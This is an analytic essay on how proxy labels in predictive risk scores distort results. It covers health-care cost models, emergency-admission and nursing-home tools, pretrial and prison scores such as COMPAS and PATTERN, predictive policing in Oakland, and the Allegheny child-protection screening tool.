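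The figure comes from a simulation that used no new label or model. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it. They stopped when the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill.

In a hypothetical programme with ten places, the score has selected eight White patients, with 7, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 chronic conditions, and two Black patients. The sickest Black patients below the cut-off have 5, 4, 4 and 3 conditions. The procedure replaces the White patient who has one condition with the Black patient who has five. It then replaces the White patients who have two and three conditions with the two Black patients who have four each. It stops there because the next swap would replace a White patient who has four conditions with a Black patient who has three. The swaps raise the Black share of the programme from 20%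 to 50%.

No hospital could do this, because the simulation uses the conditions that patients turned out to have, and a hospital has to choose beforehand. The simulation also swaps patients in only one direction, so a White patient with five conditions who fell below the cut-off would stay out even though patients with four kept their places. The 46.5% is therefore best understood as a measure of how unequal the two groups were around the cut-off. The 14.1% and 26.7% in the table are the relevant figures for the effect of a new label at this hospital. The summary by NIHCM, the health-care foundation that funded the study, correctly reports the simulated rise and the 84% reduction as separate results.

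### The case for predicting cost

Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice of cost reasonable because the programme exists partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might offer the largest savings. Ziad Obermeyer told Scientific American, for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is an efficient summary of a person's health needs, appears in many datasets and requires no cleaning. Cost was also the industry's usual measure. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies used similar methods.

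The article did not name the product, but Optum, a UnitedHealth Group business, responded publicly. Healthcare Finance News quoted a statement in which Optum thanked the researchers for "their validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost", which nobody had disputed. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* quotes a letter of 25 October 2019 in which New York's financial and health regulators called on UnitedHealth to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not racially discriminatory or stop using it.

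A hospital that wants savings should predict avoidable cost rather than total cost. As Obermeyer and colleagues read the evidence, care-management programmes do not lower spending overall. In their reading, the programmes mainly prevent the sudden deteriorations that put patients in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. In the retraining experiment, the avoidable-cost model's top group accounted for 21.5% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for the total-cost model's top group and 18.2% for that of the model trained on chronic conditions. The avoidable-cost model's top group also contained more Black patients than the total-cost model's. On this evidence, a hospital that switched from predicting total cost to predicting illness would have identified almost as much avoidable cost.

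Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, but the study did not test this. The assumption lets them predict who will be ill, which is easier than estimating how much the programme would change each patient's health. A patient with two conditions and badly controlled diabetes might gain more from an extra nurse than one with six advanced diseases, but a score trained on chronic conditions would put the sicker patient first.

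Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that a score's fairness depends on its effects on people, which suggests predicting benefit directly. But measures of benefit can also carry inequality into the score. One lung-cancer model predicts how many years of life a person would gain from screening. Black Americans live shorter lives on average, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income and where people live. The model may therefore predict a smaller gain for a Black patient partly because of those conditions.

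Clinical labels can also be incomplete. The Framingham Risk Score, an early tool for deciding who should take cholesterol-lowering drugs, predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which was more common among Black patients. Coots and colleagues describe this as possible label bias because doctors used the score to judge overall cardiovascular risk. A widely used US risk calculator included heart failure only after several revisions.

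A count of chronic conditions also misses undiagnosed illness. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compares a model trained on recorded diagnoses with one trained on blood-test results. Each model chose 10% of participants for testing, with success measured by how many of them had an unrecorded illness. Among non-white participants with unrecorded diabetes, the model trained on diagnoses found 32% and the model trained on blood tests found 89%. Both models found the same share of white participants with unrecorded diabetes.

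This is strong evidence that diagnosis records can understate need in some groups, but nearly all of the improvement came from testing more non-white people. The model trained on blood tests selected 74% of the non-white participants without a recorded diagnosis, up from 26%. Under either model, about 3% of those selected had diabetes-range blood sugar, barely more than the 2.6% that random testing of the group would have found. The shift was sensible because only 0.7% of white participants had unrecorded diabetes-range blood sugar, but the model was hardly better at identifying who was ill among non-white participants.

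### Admissions, nursing-home stays and missed appointments

Hospitals and insurers also use records of care other than bills as labels. In Scotland, where the National Health Service does not bill patients for hospital care, Public Health Scotland calculates a score called SPARRA, which estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission within a year on a scale from 1 to 99. *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission* explains that such predictions can help doctors offer care early enough to prevent some of those admissions. The inputs mostly describe past use of care. *Using machine learning to identify frequent attendance at accident and emergency services* lists earlier admissions, emergency and outpatient visits, psychiatric admissions and prescriptions, along with demographic details.

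Emergency admission is closer than cost to what this kind of care is meant to prevent, but it misses ill people who never reach hospital. The fourth version of SPARRA partly addresses this by counting death as well as emergency admission. Some admissions also cannot be prevented. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* found that this version predicts mental-health, respiratory and hormonal or metabolic admissions particularly well, and those related to pregnancy or injury less well. A high score therefore identifies people whose admissions are predictable, but a family doctor may not be able to prevent them.

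The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a similar set of models called Care Assessment Need, or CAN. Each predicts hospital admission, death, or either one, within 90 days or a year. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* covers a version the VA introduced in 2019 and trained on records from 2016. That version's label is admission or death within 90 days, so a brief hospital stay counts as much as a death.

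As a training label, death does not depend on access to care in the way that medical bills do, but a score trained on it can still underestimate a group's risk. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* describes an unpublished analysis in which the CAN score may have missed a high risk of death within a year more often in Black veterans than in White veterans. Age influences the one-year mortality model most, and Black veterans die younger on average. Applying the same relationship between age and risk to everyone may therefore underestimate a 60-year-old Black veteran's risk. If the analysis is correct, the problem is in how the model uses its inputs to predict death, and a better label would not fix it.

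nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, uses length of stay as a proxy for need. naviHealth is a UnitedHealth company that manages nursing-home and rehabilitation care for insurers. According to an Ars Technica description quoted in ACSH's *The AIgorithm That Said No*, case managers enter facts such as a patient's age, living situation and physical abilities. The tool then reportedly uses similar patients in a database of 6 million cases to estimate medical needs, length of stay and a discharge date.

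Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained one nursing-home patient's records. A naviHealth medical director cited the tool's prediction of a 16.6-day stay when asserting that the patient had recovered enough to lose Medicare coverage. The payment denial came two days later. Earlier patients may have gone home because they had recovered, because relatives could look after them or because an insurer stopped paying. An average of their stays describes past practice, and it can be accurate across thousands of patients but still be a poor guide to whether this patient can safely leave.

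UnitedHealth and patients' families dispute how much the prediction influences coverage. The families of two deceased patients sued in 2023, alleging that the tool overrode doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict to determine coverage. In March 2026 a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to produce a wide range of documents, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Three months later, the inspector general of the US health department reported that UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS Health had denied requests for several kinds of care after a hospital stay more often than other insurers. Both of the inspector general's reports flagged naviHealth, according to Becker's *Judge dismisses UnitedHealth's defamation lawsuit against the Guardian*. Higher denial rates are consistent with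 the families' allegation, but they cannot show that predicted length of stay caused the denials.

Clinics also predict missed appointments, often to decide which slots to double-book. The Becker's article *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations* describes how researchers examined one such model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, before putting it into use. The inputs included ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, and overbooking based on the model's scores could divert care from people who were already disadvantaged. The researchers rebuilt the model without personal characteristics, but recognised that this would not remove the inequality because the model still used previous missed appointments. People miss appointments for reasons such as lack of transport, which does not indicate how much they need a doctor.

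In this case the label is recorded correctly, since a patient either came or did not. The value choice is how the clinic responds to a high score. A clinic that double-books treats the patient's likely absence as spare capacity, while MetroHealth, a health system in Ohio, treated it as a sign that the patient might need help. Medical Xpress (2023) describes a trial there of adults with at least a 15% predicted chance of missing an appointment. Between January and September 2022, schedulers phoned a random selection of these patients and offered transport or a remote appointment to those who mentioned obstacles.

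### Cost prediction in 2025 and 2026

Recent publications indicate that predicting cost is still common. Coots and colleagues describe enrolling the patients with the highest predicted expenses as "a common strategy" in care management. *AI Helps Managed Care Identify High-Risk Patients Sooner and More Precisely* (Managed Healthcare Executive, October 2025) presents a study in which AI models found 41% of high-cost patients, compared with 29% for traditional methods. The study measured success by cost, although the article's title refers to high-risk patients.

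California's Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) oversees Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance for people with low incomes. The department's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) describes most traditional risk models as often focused on past cost and use of care. Medi-Cal's managed-care plans have mostly used tools that differ from plan to plan, many of them proprietary or commercial. None of these publications counts how many scores predict cost, so it is unclear how much has changed since 2019. Secrecy makes a count difficult. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026) warns that patients, clinicians and regulators often cannot see how systems used for risk scoring and other decisions work in Medicaid, the national programme that includes Medi-Cal.

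Cost remains in use partly because insurers also need to predict it for risk adjustment, in which a payer gives a health plan or medical practice more money for patients it expects to be expensive. *Risk Adjustment in Value-based Payment Models for Primary Care*, a position paper from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes the risk score as an estimate of the cost of serving each person. Cost is a much more natural label for this purpose because the payer wants to predict spending.

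Problems arise when an organisation uses a cost prediction to choose patients for care. The actuarial firm Milliman (2020) acknowledged this risk after the 2019 study and began testing its Advanced Risk Adjuster for racial bias. Even for setting payments, past spending is a poor guide when a group has received too little care. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) proposes two algorithms to make spending fairer for minority groups in Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, which accounts for more than $450 billion a year.

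California takes a different approach in its new Medi-Cal risk score, which has separate models for adverse health events, social problems such as unstable housing, and "underutilization", meaning a failure to get recommended care. If any one of the adult models places a person in the high-risk tier, that person is high-risk overall, so low use of care can now raise someone's priority. Underutilization is a major reason for high-risk ratings among adults. In tests on past data, about 57% of the adults in the high-risk tier had one of the predicted outcomes within a year, and the tier included 23% of all the adults who did. Nobody yet knows whether patients will be better off. According to DHCS's *About RSST*, health plans must start using the tiers on 1 January 2027.

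The new labels still come from insurance claims and enrolment records, which limits the need they can capture. Claims can show that a child missed a check-up, but not that an adult with undiagnosed diabetes is missing diabetes care. DHCS excluded people who also have Medicare, 17% of adult members, from the underutilisation models because it lacked their Medicare claims. It also built no such model for pregnancy. Providers often bill for months of prenatal care at once, sometimes after the birth, so the state cannot reliably tell from the claims who went without it.

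## Criminal justice: arrest standing in for crime

Courts and prisons build risk scores on police records. These records leave out crimes that nobody reported or noticed, just as hospital bills leave out illness that nobody treated. They also include arrests of people who had done nothing wrong.

### What the scores predict and what judges need to know

US law presumes defendants innocent, so a judge needs a strong reason to detain one before trial. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites Supreme Court cases from 1951 and 1987 for the view that preventing flight and preventing violent crime are among the only concerns that justify detention. Pretrial scores usually predict missed court dates and new arrests instead.

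Builders often describe a missed court date as "flight risk", even when the cause is something few people would call flight, such as a late bus. In surveys, people who missed court gave reasons such as work, scheduling and transport. Those obstacles are more common among poorer defendants, so the label exaggerates their risk of flight. The label is also usually binary, so a defendant who misses one hearing in ten looks the same as one who leaves the state after the first. Bao and colleagues add that the label is a poor guide to what would help. Text reminders, transport or childcare at court might bring back the defendant who missed one hearing, but a judge who sees only a high score cannot tell that defendant from the one who left the state.

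A new arrest is a similarly loose measure of danger, since a label like the one COMPAS uses counts a shoplifting arrest the same as one for armed robbery. Even people with high scores can be unlikely to be arrested again. When researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment, another US pretrial tool, in Kentucky, 26% of the people with the highest scores had a new arrest. The tool's guidelines say not to use it to recommend detention, but Cook County, Illinois, which adopted it in 2015, did so for the highest scorers.

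Prisons and parole boards want to know whether a person will commit another crime after release, and their tools predict rearrest, reconviction or a return to prison over several years.

### From an offence to a record

Several people have to act before an offence appears in a label. Someone must report it or an officer must see it, and police must then identify and arrest the offender. For a reconviction, a prosecutor must also bring a charge and a court must convict. For a single offence, leaving wrongful arrests aside, the chance of a conviction is

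P(offence) × P(police learn of it) × P(arrest, if they know) × P(conviction, if arrested).

The first three terms give the chance of an arrest. Groups can differ at any step, and the differences can add up or cancel out. In this invented example, two groups commit the same number of offences:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Police learn of | 400 (40%) | 500 (50%) |
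| Police make an arrest for | 200 (50% of those) | 200 (40% of those) |
| Court convicts for | 120 (60% of those) | 90 (45% of those) |

In this example, arrests happen to match offending, although police treat the two groups differently. If a prison switched its label from rearrest to reconviction, it would introduce a difference between the groups, though with some other numbers the same switch would remove one.

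Reporting is the first step at which groups differ. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites a national survey in which victims had reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. Reporting varies with the type of crime and is generally higher when the victim is Black.

Police presence affects arrests most for offences with no victim to report them. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle in which concentrating officers in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same. They also cite a study in which the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after researchers adjusted for actual speeding, estimated from mobile phone movements.

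Officers then decide whether to make an arrest. They have less discretion over a murder than over a scuffle, and in some places the law requires an arrest when someone reports violence by a partner. The initial booking charge is also partly up to the officer, and Bao and colleagues note that some pretrial tools use these charges before anyone has vetted them. Prosecutors and courts later drop or dismiss many cases.

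Unequal policing distorts a yes-or-no arrest label less, in relative terms, for people who offend very often. If each offence carries an independent chance q of arrest, a person who commits n offences has a 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ chance of at least one arrest. Suppose q is 10% in one neighbourhood and 20% in another. Someone who offends once is twice as likely to be arrested in the second neighbourhood, but someone who offends ten times has a 65% chance of at least one arrest in the first and an 89% chance in the second. Drug use is an exception because each occasion carries such a small risk of arrest. If q is 0.1% or 0.2%, a hundred occasions produce a 10% or an 18% chance of at least one arrest, so doubling the risk per occasion still nearly doubles the overall chance.

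### Drug records in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated what would happen if police used drug records to decide where to patrol. They used an algorithm that PredPol, a large US vendor, had published in a journal. It predicts the next day's crime in each part of a city from the type, place and time of earlier recorded crimes. Court scores rate people rather than places, but they also learn from police records. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California, for every day of 2011, and counted how often it would have flagged each grid square for extra patrols.

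To estimate drug use without relying on police data, Lum and Isaac combined a synthetic population matching Oakland's demographics with a 2011 national health survey that asks people about drugs. Estimated use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police records were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them. The predictive policing algorithm would have directed extra policing at Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. Lum and Isaac conclude that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime."

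They then simulated a feedback loop by assuming that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The extra crimes went into the next day's data, and the algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the places it had already flagged.

In a simpler invented case, two districts have the same amount of drug crime, and ordinary patrols record 100 incidents a month in each. By chance, the first district starts with 110 incidents on file and the second with 100. The algorithm sends extra patrols to the first district because it has more incidents on file, and officers there now record 120 a month. After a year the files contain 1,550 and 1,300 incidents, and the first district's lead has grown from 10% to 19%. The lead can never pass 20%, because the extra patrols always add the same number of incidents each month. But the second district never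 gets the extra patrols, so the initial chance difference is never corrected.

No police force acted on these forecasts. The Markup (2021), a news outlet that examined PredPol, noted that the study did not use the company's actual predictions. Other critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime, that it uses crime reports instead of arrests, and that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The Oakland data did include reports that had not led to an arrest. About 65% of the incidents were for possession, and research suggests that most drug use happens indoors. She and Isaac had chosen drugs because health surveys offer an independent comparison, which most crimes lack.

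That is a good reason for choosing drug crimes, but it limits how far the numbers apply to other crimes. Burglary records should depend less on where officers patrol, because victims usually have a reason to call the police. The 20% was also assumed, not measured. The study is strong evidence that Oakland's drug records poorly reflected where drugs were used, but much weaker evidence of how far the feedback loop has progressed in any real police force.

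### Are arrests for violence a better label?

Many researchers accept the case against using drug arrests to measure crime and use arrests for violence instead, for three main reasons. The racial mix of violent offenders in victims' reports roughly matches the mix in arrest data. Earlier studies of crimes known to the police found that Black violent offenders were, if anything, less likely than White ones to be arrested. Police also have less discretion over serious violence. Some researchers have called arrests for violence the least biased measure of offending available.

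Fogliato and colleagues tested that view on about 3.5 million violent incidents from 2007 to 2016 in 16 US states. The incidents come from a national database of crimes known to the police, so they exclude unreported crimes. Every incident involved one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. The researchers calculated how often police made an arrest.

| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
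|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Much of the racial difference in arrest rates reflects where the crimes took place. In Tennessee, the arrest rate for simple assault was 20 percentage points higher for White offenders than for Black offenders. Police in Memphis made an arrest in 26% of cases, and 89% of the offenders there were Black. The arrest rate was 54% in and around Nashville, where 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of the state's cases with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a White offender, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan.

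Some difference remained within many police agencies. Fogliato and colleagues also fitted a regression that controlled for the victim's race, any weapon, injuries, the state and other factors. The odds of arrest were about 27% higher for White offenders than for Black offenders in robbery cases, and 3–4% higher in assault cases. For rape and murder, the difference was not statistically significant. These estimates varied across subsets of the data. White offenders were typically more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was White, but this difference shrank or reversed when the victim was Black. A single figure for the effect of race is therefore misleading, a criticism the researchers apply to their own regression and to earlier studies that relied on similar ones.

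Arrest rates are low in places with many Black offenders, possibly because police put less effort into cases with Black victims or because residents who distrust the police are less willing to help them. The data cannot separate these explanations, and differences in how agencies record crime could also account for part of the pattern. Some agencies may leave out incidents that did not lead to an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look high. The database also counts most Hispanic people as White.

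For a risk score, the variation between places and offences is at least as troublesome as the racial gap. If two men, one in Nashville and one in Memphis, each have a 40% chance of committing one more simple assault that comes to police attention, the arrest rates above give the first about a 22% chance of a new arrest and the second about 10%. In Fogliato and colleagues' analysis that included incidents with several victims or offenders, police made arrests in 24% of rapes and 50% of aggravated assaults. A score trained on violent rearrest will therefore tend to underrate people likely to commit rape.

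The Oakland drug arrest records probably overstated offending in Black neighbourhoods, whereas violent arrest records may understate violence by Black offenders. A label that counts every kind of arrest combines both errors, so no single adjustment for race can correct it. On this evidence, violent arrests are a better label than drug arrests for judging danger, but they are too uneven to treat as a count of violent crimes.

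Violent rearrests are harder to predict than rearrests in general because they are rarer. Among men whom the US federal prison system's tool rated medium or high risk for violence, 32% had a violent rearrest within three years of release. The corresponding figure for the tool's general version, which counts nearly any arrest, was 68%. A builder who judges labels by predictive performance will therefore tend to favour the general label, even though it is a weaker measure of danger.

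Surveys could provide a check on arrest data, but they have errors too. Victims may misdescribe an offender, and a national victim survey cannot show what a particular defendant did, so it can help estimate the error in a label but cannot replace it. Self-reports can be linked to individuals, and Bao and colleagues cite evidence that including them makes measures of violence and crime more accurate. But people may hide their offenses, and Fogliato and colleagues note that researchers have mainly collected self-reports from young people in a few places, such as Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona. Patterns in those reports may not hold for a 45-year-old leaving prison elsewhere.

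### COMPAS and the Broward County data

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US officials can use before trial and in probation and parole decisions. Its pretrial scores include one for any reoffending and one for violent reoffending. *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) lists scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

Most of what outsiders know about COMPAS's performance comes from one Florida county, Broward. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than White ones, and critics replied that its scores were calibrated. Both sides judged the scores against recorded rearrests. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), ProPublica assembled its data by searching the county clerk's website for the criminal records of people the county had scored in 2013 and 2014, matching them by name and date of birth.

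ProPublica's two-year follow-up does not fit pretrial decisions well. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial needs to know the risk of arrest only until the case ends. Bao and colleagues point out that the data also count arrests after the case ended, when the original prediction no longer applied and officials should have made a new assessment.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also identifies a processing mistake in ProPublica's data. ProPublica dropped people without a new arrest if it could not follow them for two years, but it kept people with a new arrest even if it could not. Suppose it could follow 1,000 people for the full two years, and 360 of them had a new arrest. Another 200 entered too late to be followed that long, and 50 of those already had a new arrest. Keeping the 50 and dropping the other 150 raises the apparent rate from 36%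 to 39%. The mistake makes high scores look more accurate than they were. It does not directly affect ProPublica's main complaint, which was about the share of people without a new arrest whom COMPAS had flagged.

ProPublica reported removing from its dataset some people who had been incarcerated, but Bao and colleagues found it hard to tell exactly how it did this. If those people tended to have high scores, removing them narrows the range of scores and can distort estimates of how well COMPAS predicts.

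Many computer scientists have used the Broward data as a standard test for new fairness methods. Bao and colleagues advise them to stop, but would still let researchers use the data to learn about criminal justice, preferably with people who know how courts work. That distinction seems right, because the data can show how COMPAS scores related to later arrest records in one county, but not who reoffended. A method that makes predictions of those arrests more equal may make predictions of crime less equal.

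### PATTERN in US federal prisons

The US federal prison system uses PATTERN, a tool with far more open documentation. The First Step Act of 2018 required the government to create it and to publish a validation every year. PATTERN has four versions, one for general and one for violent reoffending for each sex. The general label is any rearrest or return to federal custody within three years of release, excluding traffic offences other than driving drunk or under the influence. The violent label is a rearrest for an act of violence.

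The general label is very broad. As the Council on Criminal Justice (2024), a think tank, explains, an arrest counts even if no charge or conviction follows. A return to prison for a technical violation (a breach of release conditions that need not be a crime) also counts.

The score affects how soon people leave prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes and activities. Those who stay at minimum or low risk on both the general and violent versions of the score earn 15. Over 360 days of participation, they earn 180 days of credit instead of 120.

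The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year. The AUC, calculated from each person's last assessment before release, was between 0.745 and 0.776 for all four versions of PATTERN. The table gives the results for men. Its last two columns compare men with the same score. A minus sign means the group had fewer rearrests or returns than White men, so PATTERN overrated the group's risk relative to that of White men.

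| Men | Rearrest or return within three years | Medium or high risk, general version | Difference from White men, general | Difference from White men, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.2% | 38.0% | – | – |
| Black | 50.0% | 59.1% | −6.6 points | +4.9 points |
| Hispanic | 42.3% | 39.2% | −4.3 points | +1.3 points |
| Native American | 72.4% | 65.3% | +12.5 points | +1.4 points (not significant) |
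| Asian | 27.7% | 26.0% | −9.3 points | −2.1 points (not significant) |

The general version overrates risk for Black men, while the violent version underrates it. The results for women are starker. Black women were less likely than White women to have a rearrest or return within three years (26.6% versus 34.2%), but the general version rated a slightly larger share of them medium or high risk (21.0% versus 19.6%).

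These are errors in predicting the label, and they would be faults even if every arrest were correct. The validation has no separate measure of crime, so it cannot show how far PATTERN misjudges offending. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for minor offences, the general version overrates Black men's relative risk of reoffending by more than 6.6 points. If Fogliato and colleagues' findings also hold for people leaving federal prison, the violent version may underrate theirs by more than 4.9 points. Both are guesses, but they show that PATTERN could misjudge offending even if the validation had found no errors.

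Critics have asked for PATTERN to predict a different outcome since the tool was new. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) repeated the request in the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice's Continued Review* (2022), asking that the tool predict only new convictions. The ACLU argued that arrests reflect policing priorities, that many do not lead to a conviction, and that people under supervision often return to prison for minor breaches.

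The Justice Department had refused in 2020, saying that it lacked the conviction data and that other federal agencies defined recidivism similarly, which made their figures comparable. The ACLU called these inadequate reasons for keeping people in prison longer. It added that the department should at least know why each person had returned to custody, and so could already leave out technical violations.

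In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, to build a reconviction label. The National Institute of Justice thought this might reduce some differences between groups, but in August 2024 it did not know when the data would be ready. A conviction requires stronger evidence than an arrest, so the new label should stop counting many people who did nothing wrong as reoffenders. But it will also miss offenders whose cases collapsed, and it will reflect the decisions of prosecutors and courts as well as those of the police. The ACLU called the change a critical but partial solution.

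PATTERN was still in use in 2026. *Federal Prisons* (2026), a January report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes version 1.3, adopted by the government in April 2022. The report found that the Federal Bureau of Prisons had not carried out all risk assessments on time, partly because of technology problems, and lacked accurate data on who took part in programmes. A better label would not fix either problem. In September the bureau announced a new office to oversee the credits (Federal Bureau of Prisons, 2026).

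### Judges use arrest records too

A court that stops using a risk score still has this problem, because judges also look at a defendant's record. But a judge can, at least in principle, ask what lies behind the record. Bao and colleagues quote the law professor Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans. She could infer little from three past arrests if the man was Black, because police there arrested Black men for trivial things all the time, but she took the same record as a sign that a White man "was really bad news". A score that leaves out race and counts prior arrests gives both men the same points for their arrests.

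A judge may not make Mayson's adjustment, and one who does is openly treating defendants differently by race. Judges can also undo any consistency a score provides. Bao and colleagues cite some studies suggesting that judges depart from a tool's recommendations more often for Black defendants than for White ones, although it is not yet clear whether this widens or narrows the racial gap in detention.

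The most useful comparison is between courts that use a risk score and similar courts that don't, but it is difficult to make. After New Jersey introduced a pretrial risk assessment in 2017, the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell sharply. But the state was also cutting back its use of cash bail, and Liu and colleagues warn that it is hard to separate the effect of a score from the effect of reforms introduced alongside it. California voters rejected a similar plan, Proposition 25, after advocacy groups raised concerns about inaccurate and biased scores.

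## Child protection and welfare fraud: past official decisions standing in for harm or fraud

The risk scores that courts and prisons use are mostly trained on arrests made by the police. In child protection and welfare fraud, the score often predicts a decision that the agency itself makes or helps to make, such as removing a child from home or ruling that a claim was improper. The agency's past decisions therefore shape the score that informs its later ones.

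A hypothetical agency receives reports about 1,000 children in each of two groups, A and B, and 100 children in each group are seriously neglected. In the first year the agency investigates every report. Caseworkers are quicker to seek removal in group B, so more children from B enter foster care. A score trained on removals then rates children in B as being at twice the risk, and in the second year the agency investigates every report about B but only a random half of those about A.

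| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously neglected, each year | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Year 1: investigated | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Year 1: removed | 50 | 100 |
| Year 2: investigated | 500 | 1,000 |
| Year 2: removed | 25 | 100 |

If the agency refits the model to all the second year's reports, the model will learn removal rates of 2.5% and 10%. The gap will have grown from twofold to fourfold, although neither the families nor the caseworkers have changed. If the agency refits the model only to the children it investigated, the model will learn 5% and 10% again, so the gap won't grow, but the caseworkers' original bias will stay in the score.

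### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a child-protection score since August 2016. State law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse or severe neglect. For other reports, most of which concern neglect, county screeners decide with a supervisor whether to investigate.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives screeners a score from 1 to 20, computed from records the county already holds on everyone named in the report, including child-protection, jail, juvenile probation and mental-health records. Each score covers about 5% of the children in the training data, with 20 for the highest-risk group, and the screener sees only the highest score among the children in the report. The choice of inputs and groupings, which the ACLU has examined, also affects who scores highly. In the version introduced in late 2018, a score above 17 for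 a household with a child of 16 or under makes an investigation the default. A supervisor can override this but has to give written reasons.

The county had good reason to want help. Screeners could already look up these records but had little guidance on how to weigh them. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) reports that screeners had turned away one in four of the children whom the model scored as highest risk. They had also investigated 48% of the lowest-risk reports, and only 1% of those investigations led to foster care within two years. These figures show that screeners predicted removals poorly, but they show how well screeners judged harm only to the extent that removal follows harm.

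The tool's first version combined two models. One predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. The other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The screener saw whichever score was higher.

The second version dropped the re-referral model, which for more than two years could give a family a high score because other people were likely to report it. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain that a high re-referral score could mean that the parents were fighting over custody and kept calling. Reporting was also the most racially unequal step in the process, so a model of future reports overrepresented Black children. Screeners thought that many of the high-scoring calls did not need investigating, and a comparison with hospital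 records suggested that the re-referral scores added nothing to the removal scores.

### Removal described as harm

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services has changed how its website describes the score. On an older page titled *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a higher score meant a greater chance of "future out-of-home placement". The current page, which has the same title, describes the score as an estimate of "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years".

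The label does not appear to have changed with the wording. In an April 2024 research review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services said the tool estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. A study published in July 2026 by a team that includes two of the tool's developers also gives the label as court-ordered removal within two years. Removal is a proxy for harm, but a parent who reads the website's wording would not learn that the score predicts what officials will do.

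### Why the developers chose removal

*Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2017) explains that measuring the risk of future harm would have required records of children whom the agency left alone after a report. Researchers who predict hospital readmission can study patients who received no follow-up care, but no child-protection office has comparable records. Allegheny had investigated about half of the reported children, and the agency's actions affected what happened to them afterwards.

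The model's developers considered several labels. Deaths and near-deaths do not depend on a caseworker's opinion, but they were too rare to model. Between April 2010 and February 2015, only 21 children died or nearly died more than 50 days after a report, and screeners had turned away 10 of those 21 reports. Substantiation, a finding by investigators that maltreatment had occurred, was also unsuitable because it lacked a very meaningful definition for most neglect reports. Foster care was common enough to predict, since about 13% of investigated children entered it within two years. It also meant that someone had been worried enough to take the child away.

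The county's list of questions included a reply to the objection that the tool merely predicts the system's own decisions. The county said that a judge decides on removal and that parents, children and the county all have lawyers, and it called the outcome "reasonably independent" of its child-welfare system. The reply has some force because a judge can refuse a removal that the county wants. But judges normally see only the families whom the county has investigated and brought to court, so a child whose neglect no caseworker noticed counts as safe.

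The developers addressed one part of the loop by training the removal model only on children whose reports the county had investigated (45,801 of 82,211 records for the second version). This keeps the screener's decision out of the label but leaves in the decisions of caseworkers and judges. It also creates a selective-labels problem. Screeners turn some families away because of information that no database contains, such as how credible the caller sounds, so a model trained only on the remaining families may overestimate the risk for those turned away.

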